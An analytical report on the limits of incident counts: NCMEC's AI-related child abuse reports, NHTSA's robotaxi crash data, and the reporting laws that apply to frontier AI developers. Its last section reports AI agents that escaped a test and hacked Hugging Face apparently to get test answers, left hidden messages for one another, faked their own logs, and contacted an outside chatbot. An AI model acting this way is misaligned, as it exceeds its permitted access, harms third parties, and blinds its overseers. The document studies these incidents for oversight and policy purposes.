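Pfefferkorn was right that the press had misread at least 78% of the reports. She was also right that AI-related reports are a small part of NCMEC's work, since 182,000 is less than 1% of 21.3 million. But Amazon's reports do not account for all of the growth. Her letter implies that other companies sent about 105,000 reports in six months, compared with at most 67,000 in all of 2024. Over the full year, reports from outside Amazon rose between sixfold and elevenfold. The range is wide because Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and it is unclear how many of them NCMEC counted as AI-related.

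### Images that companies did not label

The checkbox inflated the number of AI-related reports, but companies also overlooked AI-generated images in the files they sent. Since October 2023 the form has allowed them to label an individual image or video as AI-generated. From January 2023 to December 2025 they labelled just over 11,000 files this way, while NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000. The companies therefore labelled at most about 1 in 14 of the files that NCMEC identified.

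A company must report an abuse image whether or not AI made it, so it has little reason to check. Police have a reason to check because a real photograph may show a child in danger now, and NCMEC considers the AI label critical for sorting cases.

Amazon's reports probably contained no files to label, which would explain how Amazon ticked an AI box 380,000 times in six months while companies together labelled 11,000 files in three years.

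The two errors do not cancel out, because the first concerns reports and the second concerns files, and one report can contain hundreds of files or none. The 158,000 figure is the best available estimate of how much AI-generated material reached NCMEC, because people had examined the images. It is still a minimum, since NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files in 2025 but received 61.8 million, many of them copies that software can recognise.

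### The 8,400% rise

In November 2026 the old misreading came back. Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh and UNSW Sydney, announced that reports to NCMEC with a link to generative AI had risen by more than 8,400% in two years, as IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) relates. The percentage comes from NCMEC's count for 2023 and its revised total for 2025:

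(400,000 − 4,700) ÷ 4,700 = 84.1, or about 8,410%

*Child sexual exploitation and abuse online surges amid rapid tech change* (Columbia Mailman School of Public Health, 2025) reports a 1,325% rise from 2023 to 2024, also calculated from the base of 4,700. Childlight's percentage would have been about 31,800% with NCMEC's unrevised total of 1.5 million.

Childlight correctly calculated that NCMEC received about 85 times as many reports marked as AI-related. LBC's *Reports of AI-generated child sex abuse images soar 8,400%, Scottish group finds* described these as reports of AI-generated images. NCMEC's data cannot support that description, because the role of AI is unknown in half of the 2025 reports and many of the others may not involve a new image.

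The 2023 baseline is also weak. NCMEC began tracking these reports that year, and for most of it companies had no way to label a file as AI-generated, so some of the rise must come from companies starting to label material they were already seeing. If they had labeled 10,000 reports in 2023, the rise would have been 3,900%.

NCMEC applies this reasoning to its count of child sex trafficking reports from companies, which rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase of 1,149%. Shehan told the senators that the 2024 REPORT Act had made such reports compulsory, and that the new numbers gave a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had seldom reported before. No comparable law explains the AI figures, but a low first-year count there can also reflect how little companies reported.

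Childlight warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, as EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes. Childlight also recommended separate categories for fully synthetic images and altered pictures of real children. LBC mentioned the warning too, but well below its headline.

A useful growth rate would compare the same category in both years, such as reports of users generating or possessing AI-made material. NCMEC has published a breakdown by category only for 2025. In June 2026, after NCMEC had been publishing the total for years, Senator Ossoff of Georgia asked it to define a "generative AI nexus" and to divide the reports for every year since 2023 by sender, by type of crime and by whether a chatbot was involved (Ossoff, 2026).

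### Counts that analysts checked

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, counts material that its analysts have assessed. In the first half of 2025, the same period as NCMEC's 485,000 reports, the IWF found AI-generated material on 210 webpages, up from 42 a year earlier. Those pages contained 1,286 videos, according to The Japan Times' *AI-generated child abuse webpages surge 400%, alarming watchdog* (2025).

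The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024, according to The Christian Institute's *AI-made child abuse videos see 260-fold increase* (2026). The remaining 4,586 were images, which agrees with the "over 4,500" in UA.News' *Reports of AI-related child sexual exploitation rise by more than 8,400%* (2026).

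| IWF count of AI-generated files | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 7,644 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure |
| Both | 7,657 | 8,029 | no figure |

The number of videos rose about 265-fold in 2025 while the number of images fell by 40%, so the total rose by only 5%. The 2024 figure may include less realistic images, which made up about a fifth of that year's reports. Excluding a fifth of the 2024 images would raise the total's growth to about a third. Over the same year, NCMEC's revised total rose sixfold and its original total rose 22-fold.

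The IWF's publicity has tended to feature whichever count rose. The number of AI videos did increase 265-fold, but from a base of 13. The increase still matters because 65% of the AI videos were in the most serious legal category, compared with 46% of other videos. The number of images then recovered strongly, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reported that analysts had found more in six months than in all of 2025.

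The IWF counts an image only after an analyst has judged it to be AI-generated abuse material, which avoids the confusion that made NCMEC's checkbox count unreliable. The IWF's count is still incomplete, because it includes only what the public reports and what analysts have time to look for. Finding one large forum or hiring a few more analysts could change the total without any change in what offenders produce. The IWF also warns that even trained analysts cannot always distinguish the most convincing AI images from photographs. As image generators improve, analysts will mistake more AI images for real ones, and the count will fall further behind the number in circulation.

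## US federal crash reports for automated vehicles

Carmakers and robotaxi operators must send crash reports to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, just as online companies must send reports to NCMEC. A crash is easier to recognise than an "AI-related" file, and a robotaxi's sensors record most of what happens to it. NHTSA collects the reports to find defects, but some people have used them to argue that robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, and others to argue that they are several times more dangerous.

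### Who must report, and what

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The order requires 106 named companies to report crashes, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the May 2026 notice that renewed it. Car owners and dealers have no duty to report. The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions, as in Waymo's robotaxis. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver stays alert and ready to take over.

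In both cases, a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Drivers often grab the wheel just before impact, so without this window the data would omit many software failures. The window also means that some reports concern crashes in which a person was driving at the moment of impact.

The two technologies have different reporting criteria, because nobody is supervising a driverless car:

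| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |
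| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A company must report a crash once it has notice of it from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, without waiting to verify the facts.

These criteria took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, operators of driverless cars had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Under the amendment, operators no longer have to report most cases in which somebody lightly bumps a robotaxi. The amendment also dropped tow-aways from the Level 2 criteria and largely ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. NHTSA now keeps the older data in a separate archive.

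Waymo's figures show why reports from before and after the new damage threshold should not be treated as one series. From 2021 to 2024, its driverless cars generated about 7.4 relevant reports per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 per million. The second rate is about 25% lower, but the totals cannot show how much of the drop came from better driving and how much from the new threshold.

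### Limits that NHTSA acknowledges

NHTSA does not collect mileage, and outside estimates are a poor substitute. Mengesha and colleagues note that Waymo accounts for 68% of reports but about 49% of miles driven up to May 2025, by an industry association's estimate. Taken literally, this means Waymo has more than twice as many reports per mile as all other companies combined. But the difference could equally come from the roads each company uses, how fully it reports, or how the association made its estimate.

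A carmaker whose cars do not transmit crash data can take weeks to learn of a fatal crash. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford's cars did send it data, but Ford had not designed that system to transmit crash information.

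Tesla accounted for most of the 2,400 or more Level 2 crash reports from July 2021 to November 2023. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet. A better data link to its cars would also lead to more reports, and the two effects cannot be separated using the reports alone.

Duplicate records are a simpler but large problem. Under the old rules, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported every Cruise crash, and many companies filed updates as new records. NHTSA supplies a code for matching records of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong.

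Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information, and Tesla did so for its robotaxis until 2026. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the unredacted accounts showed that at least two of the cars had crashed while remote operators were driving them. In one case the operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence. Attributing those crashes to Tesla's software would have counted some human error as software failure.

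### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, tried to calculate a fair crash rate from these reports. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), began with 1,692 records about highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 separate incidents.

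The researchers then read the written accounts and excluded 239 incidents (about 25%) because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no real crash, as when the arm of a parking gate came down on a car. They excluded two more because the accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 incidents.

For each of these incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577, so this step removed 78%. They kept the "maybe" cases, which was the cautious choice because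 it made the automated cars look worse.

Of the 159 remaining crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and 64 of those had no human driver in the car. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, about 50 million miles over the period, so the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. They compared it with a rate for human drivers, based on police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeways, where Waymo had no driverless service at the time.

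| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |
| **All four** | **50.0** | **64** | **1.28** | **4.06** | **68% fewer** |

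The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference is 60% to 75% fewer crashes. The Austin result is based on two crashes and is compatible with rates from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. In San Francisco, the upper end of the interval is 2.3 crashes per million miles, just under the human rate, so the evidence there is much weaker than in Phoenix.

### How much rests on judgement

Whether Waymo's driverless cars appear to crash more or less often than human drivers depends on how researchers interpret the crash accounts. The cars had 372 in-scope reports, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. After the researchers removed minor incidents, the rate was 68% below the human rate.

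Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged too minor. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, repeated the classification with a language model and a written set of rules. The model judged 26.8% of comparable incidents reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

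Both methods rely on accounts written by the operators. Jang compared the model's reading with data on which part of each vehicle made contact. In 26 crashes the contact data showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model's reading matched in only 7 of them, apparently because the accounts led the model to treat the automated car as the one that was hit.

IIHS's own check also gives little reason to call its method conservative. The researchers compared their judgements with signs of police involvement elsewhere in the reports and concluded that they had probably overestimated how many crashes would reach the police. But their percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, somewhat more than the 159 they counted. This does not prove an undercount, because police can attend without filing a crash report.

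Waymo supplied the mileage used to calculate its crash rate. Its true rate could be as high as that of human drivers only if it had overstated its miles more than threefold, which is hard to believe. A smaller error would matter more in San Francisco, where the gap between the two rates is narrow.

The human crash data also have flaws. They cover whole urban areas, while Waymo drove in only part of each. The damage threshold for a police report is $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the human rate in Phoenix. Human mileage in Phoenix also fell 18% in one year, possibly because of a data error. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives 3.84 crashes per million miles and a difference of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly matters.

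The study found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so they had no occupants who could be injured. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human crashes. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 over the same distance, and would have none about a third of the time. Supporting a claim about deaths would therefore require many more miles.

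The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. The study also does not cover other companies, but Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, presented the safety evidence as being about "robotaxis like Waymo — and soon Tesla".

### Tesla's 14 crashes

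Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. By mid-January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that human drivers have a minor collision every 229,000 miles. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026) claimed that the robotaxis crash four times as often as people, and Grzelewski (2026) repeated the claim in Fortune's *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*.

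The mileage is extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles through November (Fortune, 2026). It excludes any miles the cars drove without a paying passenger, which makes the crash rate look higher.

Chance does not explain the gap, even with only 14 crashes. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and 14 observed crashes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7.7 to 23.5 for the expected number. By Tesla's estimate, human drivers would have had about 3.5 minor collisions over 800,000 miles. The robotaxis' rate is therefore between 2.2 and 6.7 times as high, if both counts include the same kinds of crashes.

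The five newest Tesla robotaxi crashes included backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, backing into another object at 2 mph, a collision with a truck at 4 mph, and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stopped. Few people would tell anyone about the first two, but the federal order requires a robotaxi company to report them because its car hit something.

Some of the 14 crashes were more serious. The earlier ones included a collision with a cyclist, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, and Tesla later amended one report to add a hospital visit.

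Applying Electrek's method to Waymo exposes the problem:

| Measure | Events per million miles |
|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis, federal reports | 17.5 (interval 9.6 to 29.4) |
| Waymo in Austin, federal reports under the same rules | 10.2 |
| Waymo in four cities, federal reports under the same rules | 5.6 |
| Human drivers, minor collisions by Tesla's estimate | 4.4 |
| Human drivers, police-reported crashes on Austin streets, from the IIHS study | 3.5 |
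| Human drivers, police-reported crashes, the national figure in the press | 2.0 |

By this method, Waymo would have crashed 28% more often than people across its four cities, and more than twice as often in Austin. When the IIHS study compared similar crashes, it found that Waymo crashed less often than people overall. Estimates of the human crash rate also differ by a factor of two, so the same 14 reports can make Tesla's crash rate look either four times or nearly nine times as high as people's. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* gives both human estimates.

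Comparing Tesla with Waymo in Austin is fairer because both companies followed the same reporting rules in the same city. Tesla has 1.7 times as many reports per mile, but the interval around its rate includes Waymo's rate. The Waymo mileage for Austin is a rough allocation, and most of Tesla's cars had a safety monitor on board who may have prevented some crashes.

If between two and five of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough for a person to report to the police, Tesla's rate would be between 2.5 and 6.3 per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. Because there are so few crashes, allowing for chance widens the range to between 0.3 and 15. Using the same definition of a crash for both removes most of the apparent gap, but too few crashes remain to rank Tesla against human drivers.

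Tesla's own safety claims also rest on too few miles. In July 2026 it announced "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles without a human supervisor (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla decides which incidents are notable, but even if the word covered every police-reportable crash, human drivers in Austin would travel that distance without one about a quarter of the time.

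Tesla later reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. That is better evidence, because human drivers would be expected to have more than four injury crashes over that distance. But Tesla's robotaxis mostly drive slowly and avoid highways, where injuries are more likely. The median speed before impact in its 43 federal robotaxi reports was 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

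### Disengagements in California

California had long collected mileage, which is missing from the data reported under the federal order. Companies testing automated cars on its public roads reported their test miles and each disengagement, meaning each time the software or the test driver ended automated driving. Anyone could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

Disengagement counts are a weak measure because they depend on the test driver's caution and the difficulty of the route as well as on the software. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, or by telling drivers to intervene less, which might be dangerous. The reports also left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation.

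California has since adopted rules that expand safety reporting beyond disengagements, so this series also has a break. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of each company's activity and never intended them to rank companies.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats both reporting systems as cases of the same mistake. Officials collect data to check compliance or spot failures, and other people then use it to compare products. The paper proposes that anyone making such a comparison first set out an "evaluation contract" stating what they want to measure, over what exposure and in which conditions, how events enter the data, and who controls the evidence.

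Lin and colleagues' advice is sound, though they have not tested it on a real comparison. The IIHS study comes close to such a test. It shows that researchers can turn compliance data into evidence about relative safety, but only for a company that publishes its mileage and only after people have read hundreds of crash accounts. Lin and colleagues also point out that the company with the best exposure data has the strongest interest in the result, a problem IIHS could not avoid.

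### What NHTSA does with the reports

NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed many investigations. It has also acted against incomplete reporting. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash, and in 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order (a binding settlement) with the company.

The reports miss dangerous behavior that does not end in a crash. Federal regulators have been investigating Waymo cars that illegally passed stopped school buses, but the order does not require a company to report these violations unless there is a collision. NHTSA relies on complaints and news stories to find such cases.

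When the order came up for renewal in 2026, NHTSA received 14 comments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, exclude minor damage and cut the 30-second window to 5 seconds, as in European rules. It argued that data without mileage could not support valid comparisons or sound policy, but none of its recommended changes would have added mileage data.

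Consumer Reports wanted fewer redactions. It also wanted to require companies that can monitor their cars remotely to look for crashes, which would have covered Ford. IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, one record per crash and an end to fully redacted accounts. It also suggested raising the reporting criteria to match what people tell the police, with a simpler form for minor crashes, so that companies would write fewer full reports. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

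NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It described the reports as an early-warning mechanism that it had not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to its burden. It can request mileage during an investigation. NHTSA also refused to shorten the 30-second window, partly because a change would make trends harder to compare with earlier years. It had accepted that drawback when it changed the damage criteria in 2025.

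NHTSA's refusal to require mileage reports is reasonable for Level 2 systems, since some carmakers barely know when their customers use them. It is harder to defend for robotaxis, whose operators must track their fleets to run a service. Waymo already publishes its mileage, and monthly figures for each city would add little to the 19,208 hours a year that NHTSA expects all companies to spend on reporting.

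NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to ask it to collect mileage. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the government was also working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda also lists an NHTSA plan to develop tests for automated driving and metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". If those metrics are rates, NHTSA will need the mileage it declined to collect in May.

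## Incident reports that frontier AI developers owe to regulators

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a much narrower duty to report incidents than robotaxi companies do. A robotaxi company must tell the US government when one of its cars backs into a pole at 1 mph. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company, and a California official said the state's reporting law did not apply.

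### What each law makes reportable

California's law, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or copies them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
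2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without an injury or a catastrophe.

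New York's RAISE Act uses the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The main difference is the deadline. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

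The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include one death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 55 requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report such incidents. Regulators will presume that makers who follow a voluntary Code of Practice comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

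| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm required | Injury, death or catastrophe, or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California | One death, or serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or rights; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
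| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 1 January 2028 | No summary of incidents required |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 |

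Article 73 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened within 15 days, or 10 days for a death. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) treats this duty as distinct from the one on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft requires sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules to report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. A count of Article 73 reports would therefore omit many power-grid failures, because operators would report them under cybersecurity law instead.

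The first official count under any of these laws is California's, due from 1 January 2027. It will cover the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has "reviewed". The office must review every report from a developer but may choose which reports from the public to review, so the total will depend partly on how much time staff have.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. They said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

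The AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the groups found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no one has reported a death or injury, which rules out the first and third kinds of incident under SB 53. The second kind would require damage on the scale of $1 billion. The fourth is much closer to applying. Faking logs looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, and the exception for tests that provoke deception may not apply because this test was designed to measure hacking skill. The outcome would depend on whether the behavior showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the law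 doesn't specify how to measure.

On 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their evidence of faked logs, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement addresses the deception, and another official could reasonably have reached the opposite conclusion. Officials in New York could disagree in the same way, because the state's law uses the same words.

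GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. Its duty to do so was not entirely clear. The Code lists cyberattacks as reportable within five days, but the Act's definition, which takes precedence, does not mention them. The Act also exempts some research, and the main model involved was an internal research model.

The notification did not tell the European Commission how often such incidents had happened. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected European companies, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, and the answers arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that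 the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment, which would let the Commission get around the research exemption.

The public learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI described its agents' role later that month. It then gave METR and Redwood access to its records, but only for the 18 days from 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

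California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The higher count came from the office's questions, not from reports under SB 53. Losing control does not always mean a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The suit relies on California's general law against unfair business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*).

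### What a count of zero means

California's first summary could accurately show no critical safety incidents in a year when one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A report can be missing for several reasons, each needing a different remedy.

| Why there is no report | What is known from 2026 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | Clearly false for losses of control | Nothing needed |
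| The developer did not detect the event | OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important | Better monitoring; reports from victims |
| The developer detected it, but the law did not cover it | The Hugging Face breach, by California's reading | A broader definition |
| The law covered it, but the developer did not report it | Unknown | Audits and whistleblowers |
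| The developer reported it, but nobody published it | Unknown, because the reports are exempt from public records law | Earlier and more detailed summaries |

Outsiders know least about whether developers withhold reports they owe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

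Regulators will often receive no reports of incidents the law covers if each incident is unlikely to be reported. For example, if each has a 20% chance of being reported, independently of the others, the chance that five incidents produce no report is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Chance that an incident is reported | Chance of no report from five incidents | Incidents needed before zero reports has a chance below 5% |
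|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.001% | 2 |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |

The independence assumption gives a high estimate of the chance of a report. If the 20% is the chance that a company's lawyers read the law as covering escapes from tests, one reading decides all five cases, and the chance of no report is 80%.

A year without reports is still some evidence that no incidents occurred. Suppose an official thinks that no incidents and five incidents are equally likely, and that each incident has a 20% chance of being reported. If those chances are independent, a year without reports should raise the official's probability of no incidents from 50% to about 75%. If a single legal reading decides whether all the incidents are reported, the probability should rise only to about 56%. With independent 90% chances of reporting, the official could be almost certain that there had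 been no incidents. Checking whether companies report would therefore make a year without reports far more informative, even if the checks uncovered nothing.

### The case for near misses and internal incidents

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a brief by Zaheed Kara in September 2026 that makes seven recommendations. Two of them would extend developers' reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

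The statistical argument for counting near misses is strong. Suppose, hypothetically, that one loss of control in 500 injures somebody. After 80 losses of control, a regulator who counted only injuries would have an 85% chance of recording none. If losses of control doubled to 160 the next year, the injury count would most likely still be zero. A count of near misses would show the increase clearly, because a count of 80 typically varies by only about 9 through chance.

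Near misses can also show whether a repair worked, a use of incident data that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped from its test environment again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that account is right, detection worked but automatic shutdown did not. Other developers would benefit from knowing this, but no state law would have required OpenAI to report the incident unless it counted as dangerous deception.

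Internal use matters because companies run models before releasing them, sometimes with weaker safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. SB 53 does not exclude internal incidents. Its reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their internal risk assessments. But few internal incidents will injure anyone, so the harm requirement excludes most of them from reporting. In the EU, the Code covers a model's entire lifecycle, but the Act's research exemption makes it arguable whether the Act covers models that never reach the market.

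Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, repair plans from developers, checks that developers carry them out, and a way to share the lessons across the industry. The Hugging Face case supports the call for independent investigations, since OpenAI set the limits of the only outside investigation. Even the EU, where OpenAI did report the breach, does not require an independent inquiry.

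### Objections to wider reporting

Companies would have to pay for wider reporting, and regulators would have to read the reports. These burdens are a weak objection to reporting by frontier developers, which are few and mostly rich. Stanford HAI adds that governments can build reporting systems in stages, without a large new agency.

Noise is a more serious problem. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned that New York's proposed cybersecurity rules would lead to over-reporting, and asked for a materiality threshold so that companies would report only events that matter. NCMEC's experience with Amazon shows that over-reporting does happen. An AI company running thousands of agents might record a minor breach of the rules every few minutes, and a regulator could easily miss a serious one.

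The Code uses the usual definition of a near miss, an event that could have become serious. This does little to limit what counts, because almost any failure could have become serious under some circumstances. A workable rule would name observable events, such as an agent reaching an outside network without permission or altering its own logs. Developers could send a monthly tally of minor events and full reports on the worst ones, much as NHTSA sets different deadlines for minor and serious crashes.

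Counting near misses also rewards companies that look less carefully. Bonta's figure of more than 80 comes from a company that searched its records after a public scandal, and Anthropic's three incidents are break-ins at outside organisations. Ranking the companies by these two numbers would mean comparing different events found through different amounts of searching.

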